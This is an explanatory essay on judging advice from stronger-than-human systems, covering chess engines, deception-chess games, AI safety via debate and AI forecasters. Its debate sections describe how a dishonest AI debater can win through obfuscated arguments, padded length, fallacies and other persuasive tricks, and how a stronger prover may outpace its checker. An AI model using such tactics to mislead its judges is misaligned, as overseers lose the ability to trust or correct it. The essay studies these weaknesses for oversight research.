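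Suppose a club player reaches a position where the engine's best move gives up the queen. The sacrifice wins by force if the player finds three difficult moves in a row. The player has a 70% chance of finding each move, and still wins 20% of the time after missing one. The alternative is to trade queens and play a simpler endgame with an extra pawn. The table gives the chance of winning in each case, counting every game as a win or a loss. The sacrifice wins 47% of the time for the club player, who has a 34% chance of finding all three moves (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and wins 20% of the remaining games.

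| | If the engine plays on | If the club player plays on |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the queen | 100% | 47% |
| Trade queens | 90% | 65% |
| No advice | 100% | 55% |

The engine's best move is therefore worse advice for this player by 18 percentage points. It is even worse than no advice, because it lowers the player's chance of winning from 55% to 47%. The sacrifice would be better advice for a player with at least an 83% chance of finding each difficult move.

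### Testing advice that allows for mistakes

To apply this rule, an adviser needs a good model of how the person plays. Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from Lichess games to imitate players of any chosen rating and predict how their games would end. They compared its recommendations with those of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines.

In a simulation, they took 100,000 random positions from games at each of five skill levels, from a rating of 800 (typical of a near-beginner) to 2400 (typical of a very strong player). From each position they tried three moves: the person's actual move, Stockfish's top move and the move with the highest human action-value. The imitation players then finished the game 64 times after each move.

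The move tailored to the human player did best at every level. Its advantage over Stockfish's move shrank from just over 2% for players rated 800 to about 0.3% for those rated 2400, because stronger players can follow up the engine's moves more reliably. The test somewhat favoured the tailored moves, because the same network chose them and then played out the games. The imitation opponents also had the same rating as the player, so some tailored moves may have worked by setting problems that a stronger opponent would have solved.

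The researchers ran a better test with 20 real players from local chess clubs, rated from 800 to 2400. Each played 30 games against the imitation program. Every game began just after one of the three kinds of move, and the participant played on alone. Detecting such small differences in ordinary positions would have required tens of thousands of games, so the researchers selected positions where their model predicted that the tailored move would win at least 20% more often than either alternative.

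Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the tailored move than after Stockfish's move or the typical human one. In the lowest-rated group, the tailored move's advantage over Stockfish's was more than 35%. Players rated above 2000 did equally well after either recommendation, though the model had predicted the same 20% advantage for them. The model seems to have underestimated how well strong players handle the positions Stockfish prefers.

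These results help explain the "uncharted waters" effect. All participants took over after somebody else's move, so copying an answer could not have reduced their effort more in one condition than in another. Yet weaker players did much worse after Stockfish's moves, so the positions themselves must have been harder to play. Since the researchers selected those positions to show a large difference, we can't tell how much of the decline in Poulidis and colleagues' experiment came from hard positions and how much from reduced effort.

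The tailored adviser also helped weak and strong players in different kinds of position. Narayanan and colleagues analysed a version that stepped in on about 5% of moves. When it advised players rated 800, the opponent's king was exposed unusually often, which suggests that these players had reached a winning attack and needed help to finish it. Among players rated 2400, an exposed king was not one of the ten features that most distinguished the positions where the adviser stepped in, probably because strong players already know how to finish such attacks.

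### Correct for whom

A recommendation can therefore be correct for an engine and wrong for the person who asked for it. This also makes advice harder to judge by its outcome, which depends partly on how well the person carries it out. Suppose the club player is 90% sure that the queen sacrifice is sound, and would lose 53% of the time if it were sound and 80% of the time if it were not. After following the advice and losing, the player should still be about 86% sure, by Bayes' rule, that the sacrifice was sound. If the engine had played on instead, one loss would have shown that the sacrifice did not win by force.

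Stockfish's record is weak evidence of how a club player will do after copying one of its moves, because Stockfish earned its reputation in games where it made every move for its side. Better evidence would come from players of similar strength to the club player who followed a single recommendation and then played on alone.

Advice tailored to a player is hard to check. If a coach reviewed the game with Stockfish, the trade of queens would show up as an inferior move, as would deliberately bad advice from a dishonest adviser. The coach would need to know how this player tends to handle both positions to see that the trade was good advice. The adviser could also misjudge the player. If it underestimates them, it will recommend simple moves that waste some of their chances, and they may never find out that a better move was available.

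A doctor who recommends a treatment faces a similar choice. The most effective drug may require a patient to take pills at exact times for months, while a slightly weaker one works after a single injection. For a patient who often forgets pills, the weaker drug may be the better recommendation. A specialist who considered only how well each drug works when taken as directed would think the doctor had made a mistake.

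### When the adviser stays available

So far the adviser has spoken only once, but many AI systems can answer a follow-up question at every step. In the queen-sacrifice example, suppose the engine will also supply some of the three difficult moves:

| Difficult moves the engine will supply | Club player's chance of winning after the sacrifice |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| One | 59% |
| Two | 76% |
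| All three | 100% |

Suppose too that a couple of tips would make little difference in the endgame after the queen trade, because players lose such endgames through many small inaccuracies. The player's chance of winning there stays at about 65%. The sacrifice is then the better recommendation only if the engine will supply at least two of the difficult moves.

Narayanan and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they let the adviser step in repeatedly. They simulated 2,560 games for each combination of rating, type of advice and threshold for stepping in. The tailored moves worked better than Stockfish's when the adviser chose up to half of the moves for players rated 800, but only up to 5% for players rated 2400. In a game of 40 moves, this would be about 20 moves for the weaker player and 2 for the stronger one. Above these limits, Stockfish's moves worked better at every rating.

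Weaker players need more help before the engine's plan becomes safe, because they are likely to spoil it whenever they choose a move themselves. Strong players can often continue the plan between recommendations. But the exact percentages depend on a simplifying assumption. The tailored adviser chose each move as if the player would receive no more help, which became less accurate the more often the adviser stepped in.

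An ideal adviser would instead estimate the result for the person and adviser together, including the help it expected to give later. This estimate would equal the human action-value if the adviser gave no further advice, and the engine's action-value if it chose every later move. Otherwise, the best recommendation depends on how often the person will ask for help and whether they will follow the advice. The simulations assumed that players always obeyed, but a person who accepts the sacrifice may later reject one of the difficult moves because it looks wrong too. They may then do worse than if they had ignored the engine from the start.

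When a player follows the engine on every move, the engine's best move is the right recommendation, but the player's skill no longer matters. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, warns against treating every improvement from AI assistance as a successful partnership. It reserves "synergy" for cases where a person and an AI together do better than the AI would alone. A club player who copies Stockfish throughout a game will play far better than usual, but only as well as Stockfish. The result also doesn't show whether the player could recognise a bad recommendation.

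On-demand help can also slow learning. INSEAD Knowledge describes a 12-week training programme in which more than 200 chess students received automatic AI tips at key moments. The researchers randomly chose some of the students to also have a button that let them ask for more help whenever they wanted. Those students improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the students without the button. The students with the button therefore gained less of the skill they would need to play without the AI or to judge its moves.

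## Telling honest advisers from dishonest ones

The chess players in those studies had no reason to suspect that the engine's advice was meant to make them lose. *Lying to chess players for alignment*, a post by Zane on the forum LessWrong in October 2023, proposed an experiment in which players would have reason to suspect their advisers. A weak player faces a stronger opponent, with help from three advisers who play better than both players. One adviser wants the weak player to win and the other two want the weak player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which. The advisers may not use a computer.

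### Two games with liars

Zane organised two such games. In *Deception Chess*, Zane's account of the first, the player, Alex, has a rating of roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers have ratings of 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a chess program that Zane rated at 1200 to 1300. A player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9% of the points on average, so Alex would probably have lost without help. He won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that the honest adviser was Aphyer, who was one of the liars.

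On move 30, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler endgame that looked winning. Everyone else was suspicious of the sacrifice, and Alex played something else. Zane later wondered whether it would have been better not to suggest suspicious-looking moves, even when they seemed right, but thought that withholding them would be risky and hard to do well. In the liar calculation, an honest adviser has the same incentive to withhold surprising claims, because a single one destroys most of the recipient's trust.

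On move 21, Zane advised putting the queen on a square that Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, also believed was best. To keep Alex from playing there, Aphyer falsely claimed to worry that Black could trap the queen and suggested that Zane was plotting to help Black. Alex chose a more cautious move. When the advisers checked the game with an engine, they found that Black really could have trapped the queen. Aphyer had accidentally saved Alex from a blunder and gained his trust by doing so.

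Alex said he mostly judged the moves and did not try to work out who was lying. He could often recognise a good move he would not have thought of himself. He also took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. That made sense, because the honest adviser had to be one of those supporting it. But an honest adviser can be wrong. White's first big mistake was a move that one of the liars suggested and Zane did not recognise as bad.

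The skill gap was wider in the second game. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. They could seldom discuss more than the next move or two with him, so they argued from general strategic ideas, and the honest adviser, Conor, found it harder to justify his suggestions. On move 22, one of the liars told Max to capture a rook. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder, but time was running out and Max took the rook. White took his queen and later checkmated him. Max said afterwards that he was sure this adviser was a liar, but he had believed there was only one liar in the group.

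The first game shows that a player can benefit from a mixture of honest and dishonest advice without knowing whom to trust. Two games can't show how often this happens, or that the wider skill gap caused Max's defeat. Max also misunderstood chess notation and felt short of time, while Alex's opponent gave away pawns for nothing. Aphyer had planned to build trust and betray Alex later, but the game ended too soon. In a longer game, Alex's misplaced trust might have kept him from winning.

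### How AI debate works

The chess advisers could say whatever they liked, and no rule made them settle a disagreement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a stricter format. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements defending their own answer and attacking the other's. A person judges which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. Neither is told to lie, and both may give the same answer.

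Debate is mainly a training method. If honest answers usually win, the systems should learn to give them, and can later answer questions without debating. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose an AI system has written a 1,024-task plan to move a hospital into a new building over one weekend, with a guarantee that intensive care will never lose power. The hospital's director cannot check every task. A second system, rewarded for exposing a flaw, predicts that the plan will fail.

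The first system must now state how things will stand after task 512, including which patients will have moved and which generators will be running. The second system says whether the error comes before or after that point. The first then describes how things will stand at the middle of the disputed half, and they repeat this until, after ten halvings, they disagree about a single task. This is number 611, in which workers take the backup generator through the east door. The second system says that the generator is 140 centimetres wide and the door only 120, which the director checks with a tape measure.

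If the generator doesn't fit, the director can reject the plan without understanding the rest. If it does fit, the second system loses and the director accepts the plan, although nobody has checked the other 1,023 tasks for the director. Accepting it is reasonable only if the second system would have found any real flaw and led the debate to it.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to describe how much such a judge could achieve in principle. Let H be the judge's decision. If one system makes a statement x and nobody replies, the judge can recognise a correct answer when some x makes H accept it. This corresponds to the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent replies with y, the answer wins only if

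there is an x such that, for every y, H(x, y) accepts.

Each further exchange adds another layer. With perfect players and enough rounds, a judge who can check only simple statements could settle any problem in PSPACE, the much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real AI systems do not play perfectly and people are not reliable algorithms.

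Similarly, a Go novice who sees AlphaGo's move 37 can't tell whether it is good, but can watch two strong programs play on from there and count the score at the end. The game follows only one of a vast number of possible lines of play, but that line is informative because both players are strong.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment without people. The judge was a neural network that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to name its false answer in advance, the honest one won 89% of the time. When the dishonest program could change its answer to suit the pixels already revealed, the honest one won only 74% of the time. The hospital debate similarly requires the first system to commit to a description of the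 halfway point before it knows which half the other will attack.

A format like this might have saved Max, given enough time to look at the board. His advisers' dispute about the rook depended on whether White could then take his queen, and even a beginner can check that.

### Errors that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem with this approach. They had people debate questions, many of them about physics, in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

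A dishonest debater can start with a false answer and look for a supporting claim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true. The debater then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and keeps going. Before long, either the argument rests on several substantial falsehoods or the debater is defending something that happens to be true. The debater doesn't need to know which claims are false, so an opponent can't expose the error by asking.

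Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, to illustrate the problem. Quick tests show that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. When the honest debater guesses one, the dishonest debater splits that range again.

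The hospital director would face the same difficulty if the second system correctly predicted, perhaps from experience with similar plans, that this one would fail but could not identify why. At each of the ten halvings, it would have to guess which half contained the faulty task, so it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching that task. Otherwise, the director would check a sound task and approve a bad plan.

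Honest experts need long arguments too, so judges can't screen out dishonest ones by rejecting every long argument. If an argument has 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. Someone who wants to discredit a correct argument of this length can say that it probably contains an error, without having to find one. A judge who checks a single step will almost certainly find it correct, whether or not the whole argument is sound.

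The problem is especially relevant to an adviser with unusual foresight, because its best reasons may not be arguments. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably confident of many things they could not prove to a layperson step by step, because their confidence comes from long experience. Much of AlphaGo's confidence in a position likewise came from patterns in earlier games. If AlphaGo had been required to defend move 37 in steps a spectator could follow, its argument would have differed from its actual grounds for the move, and it might have been no better than its opponent at finding errors in that argument.

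### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that an honest opponent no longer has to find the error. One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim, marks the estimate as too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim into smaller ones. The process repeats until it reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

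The prover gains points from the estimator when an estimate is wrong in the direction the prover named, and loses points when it is wrong in the other direction. Nobody judges whether the subclaim is true until the last round, so the rules compare each estimate with the estimator's later estimates for the subclaim's parts. This catches an estimator that contradicts itself.

Suppose the prover's conclusion requires ten subclaims to be true, but one is false and neither system can identify which one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and bets that the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, for an average of zero. The opposite bet also averages zero. The estimator can therefore reject the whole argument because one of the ten is false, without losing points for failing to identify it.

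If all ten subclaims are true but a dishonest estimator gives each a 90% probability, an honest prover can gain 0.1 points every time by betting that an estimate is too low. This small advantage shrinks tenfold with each further level of subclaims.

An honest prover gains more when the conclusion doesn't depend on every subclaim. If the conclusion needs only six of the ten subclaims, an estimator that rejects it must rate at least five as false. Its estimates then average no more than 50%, so the prover can find one to bet against and gain at least 0.5 points.

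Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this difference as a number, ρ. Suppose each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if the chance that these errors change the conclusion is never more than ρ × ε. In the example, ρ is 10 when all ten subclaims must hold and 2 when six are enough. Over three levels, these factors multiply to 1,000 and 8. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly in proportion to these products, so training takes far fewer debates when arguments are stable. A July 2026 version of the paper corrected an error in its main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

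By the theorem, an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. A dishonest prover cannot gain on average from obfuscation, whether or not its argument is stable, as long as the estimator can use somewhat more computation than the prover. So when the method fails, it tends to reject good arguments, such as long proofs in which every step must hold or correct advice that depends on a delicate chain of reasoning.

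For this reason, Barnes thought the new method left her original problem unsolved. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work, she praised the mathematics but said the difficulty had always been to accept sound arguments while rejecting obfuscated ones. A judge who rejects everything that might be obfuscated avoids being fooled, but only by replacing over-reliance with under-reliance.

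The guarantee also assumes that the two systems have similar knowledge. Irving acknowledged in the same discussion that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't answer. He also called systematic bias in human judges a big issue, since the final verdict depends on them. Even if honesty is the best strategy, the systems may not learn it in training. An early attempt to train language models with this method failed, apparently for that reason.

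### What happens with human judges

In most early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Often they had read a long story, and the judge had to answer a question about it without seeing the text. Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this with human judges, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker models and people reach the right answer. Their judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for a wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the human judges' errors with a single adviser occurred because the adviser hid the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can point to the missing passage.

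Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people without hiding a text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements in each pair, in three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges were non-experts, and about half began with a false general belief about the subject. They chose the statement they thought true before and after reading the debate. Other participants questioned a single adviser who argued for one of the statements.

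| How people received the arguments | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People's answers improved significantly with debate but not with a single adviser. But the study collected only 507 human judgments across five conditions, or about 100 in each, so a score of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. The people who read debates also started ten points below those who heard a single adviser, so they had more room to improve.

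The group votes, which came from a reanalysis of individual answers, were the most accurate. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. Confidence was a better guide, since 75% of the post-debate judgments held with at least 85% confidence were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments in that analysis. These confident judgments were only about a quarter of the total, so a director who acted only on them would leave most questions undecided.

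These gains are useful but far from what someone would need before following dangerous advice. In her exchange with Irving, Barnes argued that experiments should test whether judges reach the correct answer with very high reliability. A method can outperform other methods by a statistically significant margin and still be wrong much too often.

Persuasive tricks can also affect the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the whole story, but the judges saw only the facts the debaters presented. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use extra length, technical-sounding language, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information. These tactics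 moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

The researchers designed the experiment to find such an effect, keeping only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one AI judge. The experiment therefore shows that people are vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how often AI systems would discover these tactics in training. People who correctly identified the side using a tactic chose that side less often (48% against 63%), but only 30% identified it.

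Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is much larger than the effect of the tactics. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so some of the gap may be because two of the mysteries were easier. The two figures average 52%, close to guessing. The task was hard because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspects whom readers of the original stories most often thought guilty. They didn't test people without a debate, so we can't tell whether the debates helped.

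### Missing facts and missing skill

The judges in these experiments mostly lacked facts. Someone who wrongly believes that supersonic airliners never existed needs information and a reason to believe it. Max had a different problem: he could see every piece on the board but could not evaluate the position. An adviser with superhuman foresight will often leave people with the same problem.

Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that debate is less helpful when the debaters have no private information. In those cases, judges who read debates did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly. Another experiment found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A superhuman adviser would easily meet this condition, but that isn't enough if the judge can't follow the decisive point.

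Researchers can choose how capable an AI judge is, so AI judges provide some evidence on how a judge's skill affects the value of debate. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several language models without giving them any beliefs in advance. The capable GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Three small models got worse, although the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma 3 4B, which fell from 72% to 48%. Small language models fail in different ways from people, so this is only a hint that judges need a certain level of skill before debate helps them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues (2025). Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

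Debate can make up for a judge's lack of expertise if the argument ends in something the judge can check without it. The hospital director, who knows nothing about moving generators, can still measure a door. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater says a particular lemma is the first mistake, and the two argue until they disagree about one small inference. The judge may be able to see that this inference follows from statements both sides accept, without knowing what all the words mean. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, because a debater might hide a flaw in a step that only looks logical.

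Many disputes don't come down to a question the judge can easily answer. Two chess advisers who disagree about a quiet move may end up disagreeing about whether a knight is worth more than a bishop in that position, which the player lacks the skill to judge. They could play the position out, but the result would depend on how well each side played. Some decisions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and the judge can check any one of them without knowing how strong they are together.

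*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) argues that adversarial debate demands too much of weak judges. It proposes that AI systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This could help two honest advisers find the fact that needs checking. If an adviser were dishonest, the judge would also need some assurance that the two had not agreed to leave out the point that mattered.

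Breaking a problem into smaller parts can hide dishonesty. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues studied questions on which the language model GPT-5-mini was unsure of its answer. The model split each question into parts, people answered the parts it was least sure about, and the model combined the results. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on a set of very hard academic questions. But on the three sets of questions about detecting deception, none of the final answers were correct. These sets were small, and unlike in a debate, no opponent could object to how the model had divided the question. Xu and colleagues think the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI system in it was deceiving anyone.

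## AI forecasters and predictions that cannot yet be checked

The researchers who ran those debates knew the right answers, so they could count how often the judges found them. When an AI system predicts an event that is years away, nobody knows the answer yet. The recipient can still examine the system's reasons and its record on questions whose answers are now known. AI forecasters now have an excellent record on such questions, but some of the predictions people care about most are very different from those questions.

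### How an AI forecaster works

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models inside a program that takes them through a research process. Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict world events, runs some simple ones and describes them in *FutureEval Spring Results*. Each bot searches the news and then gives the model a prompt of about 30 lines. The model has to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, how the event might fail to happen and how it might happen before it states a probability. The bot repeats this five times and combines the answers.

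Companies that specialise in forecasting build more elaborate systems. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date. Several models make forecasts from the remaining results, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

In July 2026 the writer Scott Alexander tested a system from the company FutureSearch for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system's answer was 7%, with 212 sources cited, and it took five minutes and cost $8. The reasons given were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that 50 years of work on vaccines had failed, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. A rival system from the company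 Preseen gave 8.8%. Alexander also asked a superforecaster, a person with a tested record as one of the most accurate forecasters of world events, and she said 5% to 10%.

Anyone can check the number of cold viruses, much as the hospital director could measure a door. But whether the answer is 7% rather than 3% or 15% depends on how the model weighs many facts together, which a reader can't easily check. The agreement between the three forecasts is mildly reassuring, though all three could draw on the same published evidence and so make the same mistake.

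### Scoring a forecast

If colds do halve by 2040, the forecast of 7% may still have been reasonable, because events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. Forecasters therefore need a score that they can average over many questions. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, which LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) used as the benchmark for having no information.

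The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says so can expect a score of 0.16. Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 60% would worsen the expected score to 0.20.

A forecaster's average score is much less useful for detecting errors in small probabilities. Suppose events of some kind each have a 5% chance of happening, and a forecaster always gives them 1%. This error worsens the forecaster's average score by only 0.0016. Over 20 unrelated questions, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, in which case this forecaster will score better than one who correctly said 5%. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent average score and still be wrong by a factor of five about rare events, including those that would surprise people most.

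### Level with the best people

In 2023, the language model GPT-4 made less accurate forecasts than a crowd of people. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

Metaculus compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters it chose for their track records. It combines each group's forecasts and scores the two teams against each other. When a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the bot team's probability and q is the professionals'. The results up to the summer of 2026 come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published in December. For each score, the last column shows the probability the professionals would have assigned to the actual outcome if the bots had assigned it 50%.

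| Season | Professionals' lead per question | Professionals' probability if the bots said 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | 56% |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | 60% |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 50.1% |

The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individual professionals did somewhat better than the team result suggests, since four of the ten outranked every bot, down from nine in the spring. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half.

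The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench. Half of its questions concern data series such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

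But the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute itself acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

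People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about 50 questions. In the spring of 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. A simple bot that Metaculus ran on an older Claude model ranked 33rd among the 54 most active participants, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, so the elaborate research process seems to matter. Early in the summer Cup, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on August 20, with the contest still running, a bot was leading and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, cautioned that tournament places are weaker evidence than a strict comparison between people and AI systems. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) listed the Cup among the contests in which AI forecasters equalled or beat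 top humans.

### Copying the market

Some of this success may come from copying other people's forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 36 cents, traders as a group consider the event about 36% likely. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment pointed out that the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

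In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting those prices unchanged. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and constant answers of 50% score 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
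| The price itself | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models added little information to the market price and would have done better by repeating it. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price when tested on their own, which is a fair test because other people had already singled them out. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and some mentioned it in their reasons.

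Copying a good market price is a sensible way to make accurate forecasts, but it weakens the record as evidence about implausible predictions, because the record then mostly reflects questions on which the system agreed with everyone else. Suppose a system repeats the market price on 900 of 1,000 questions. On each of the other 100, the market price implies a 30% chance and the system forecasts 50%, and 30% of those events happen. The system's independent judgement is poor, yet its average Brier score is only 0.004 worse than the market's, a drop of less than one point on ForecastBench's index.

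Someone deciding whether to believe a system that contradicts the crowd should therefore check how accurate its past disagreements were. Flahavan reports in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that the hedge fund Bridgewater built a system that was less accurate than busy prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the market price still gave better forecasts than the price alone, so some of its disagreements with the market must have been useful.

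A Financial Times test, summarised by Good Judgment, was less encouraging. An AI system predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions about as well as the market did, and it wrote that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the Fed cut rates in September 2025, the market put the probability of a cut at a little over 90%, and the AI system at one point put it below 90%, while the superforecasters held at 100%. The superforecasters were closest, but one decision is weak evidence of which forecast was better.

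### A treaty and a mathematical proof

An AI forecaster can't copy a market price on a question that no market covers. In July, Alexander asked the two systems one such question, how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres' activity. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People in Alexander's own movement, who worry about the dangers of AI, had just put a great deal of money and effort into bringing about such a treaty.

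He rejected the figures because, he argued, AI forecasters have proved themselves on questions such as who will win the next election, and this treaty was too different from those questions. He added that AI experts, including many safety advocates, had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. He acknowledged an apparent inconsistency, writing "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview," although the same post predicted that the public and politicians would pay too little attention to AI forecasters.

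In November Alexander reported a forecasting failure that supported his argument. That summer, top human and AI forecasters had given only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in 2026. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, recounts that OpenAI announced in September that one of its models had helped solve one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. On November 20, the day after Alexander's post, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in a form that a computer could check. The hypothesis had been unsolved for more than 150 years, as Golden (2026) notes in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy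 Grail of math problems*.

If an event happens after forecasters gave it a 5% chance, their forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. But one such miss doesn't prove that they were bad at this kind of question, since one in 20 events with a 5% chance should happen. How much the miss should count against them depends on how plausible a blind spot was beforehand. Suppose you thought there was a 20% chance that forecasters underestimate AI so badly that the breakthroughs they call 5% likely happen 40% of the time. After this miss, Bayes' rule would raise that chance to 67%.

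Alexander thinks the blind spot is real, because forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Some experts he spoke to disagreed. The evidence is hard to weigh because AI forecasts tend to fail together. If progress is generally faster than forecasters expected, dozens of their predictions will be too low for the same reason, and counting each as a separate failure would exaggerate the evidence of a blind spot. The Riemann proof likewise adds less evidence than it might seem to, because it came so soon after the Navier–Stokes result.

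### When to reject a good forecaster

The Millennium forecast only partly supports Alexander's judgement about the treaty. Both questions depend on how fast AI improves, which forecasters seem to underestimate. But the treaty also depends on whether two rival governments can agree and trust each other's inspections, which is much closer to the questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation. Faster progress could also move the treaty forecast in either direction, because it might frighten governments into an agreement or give them more reason to race.

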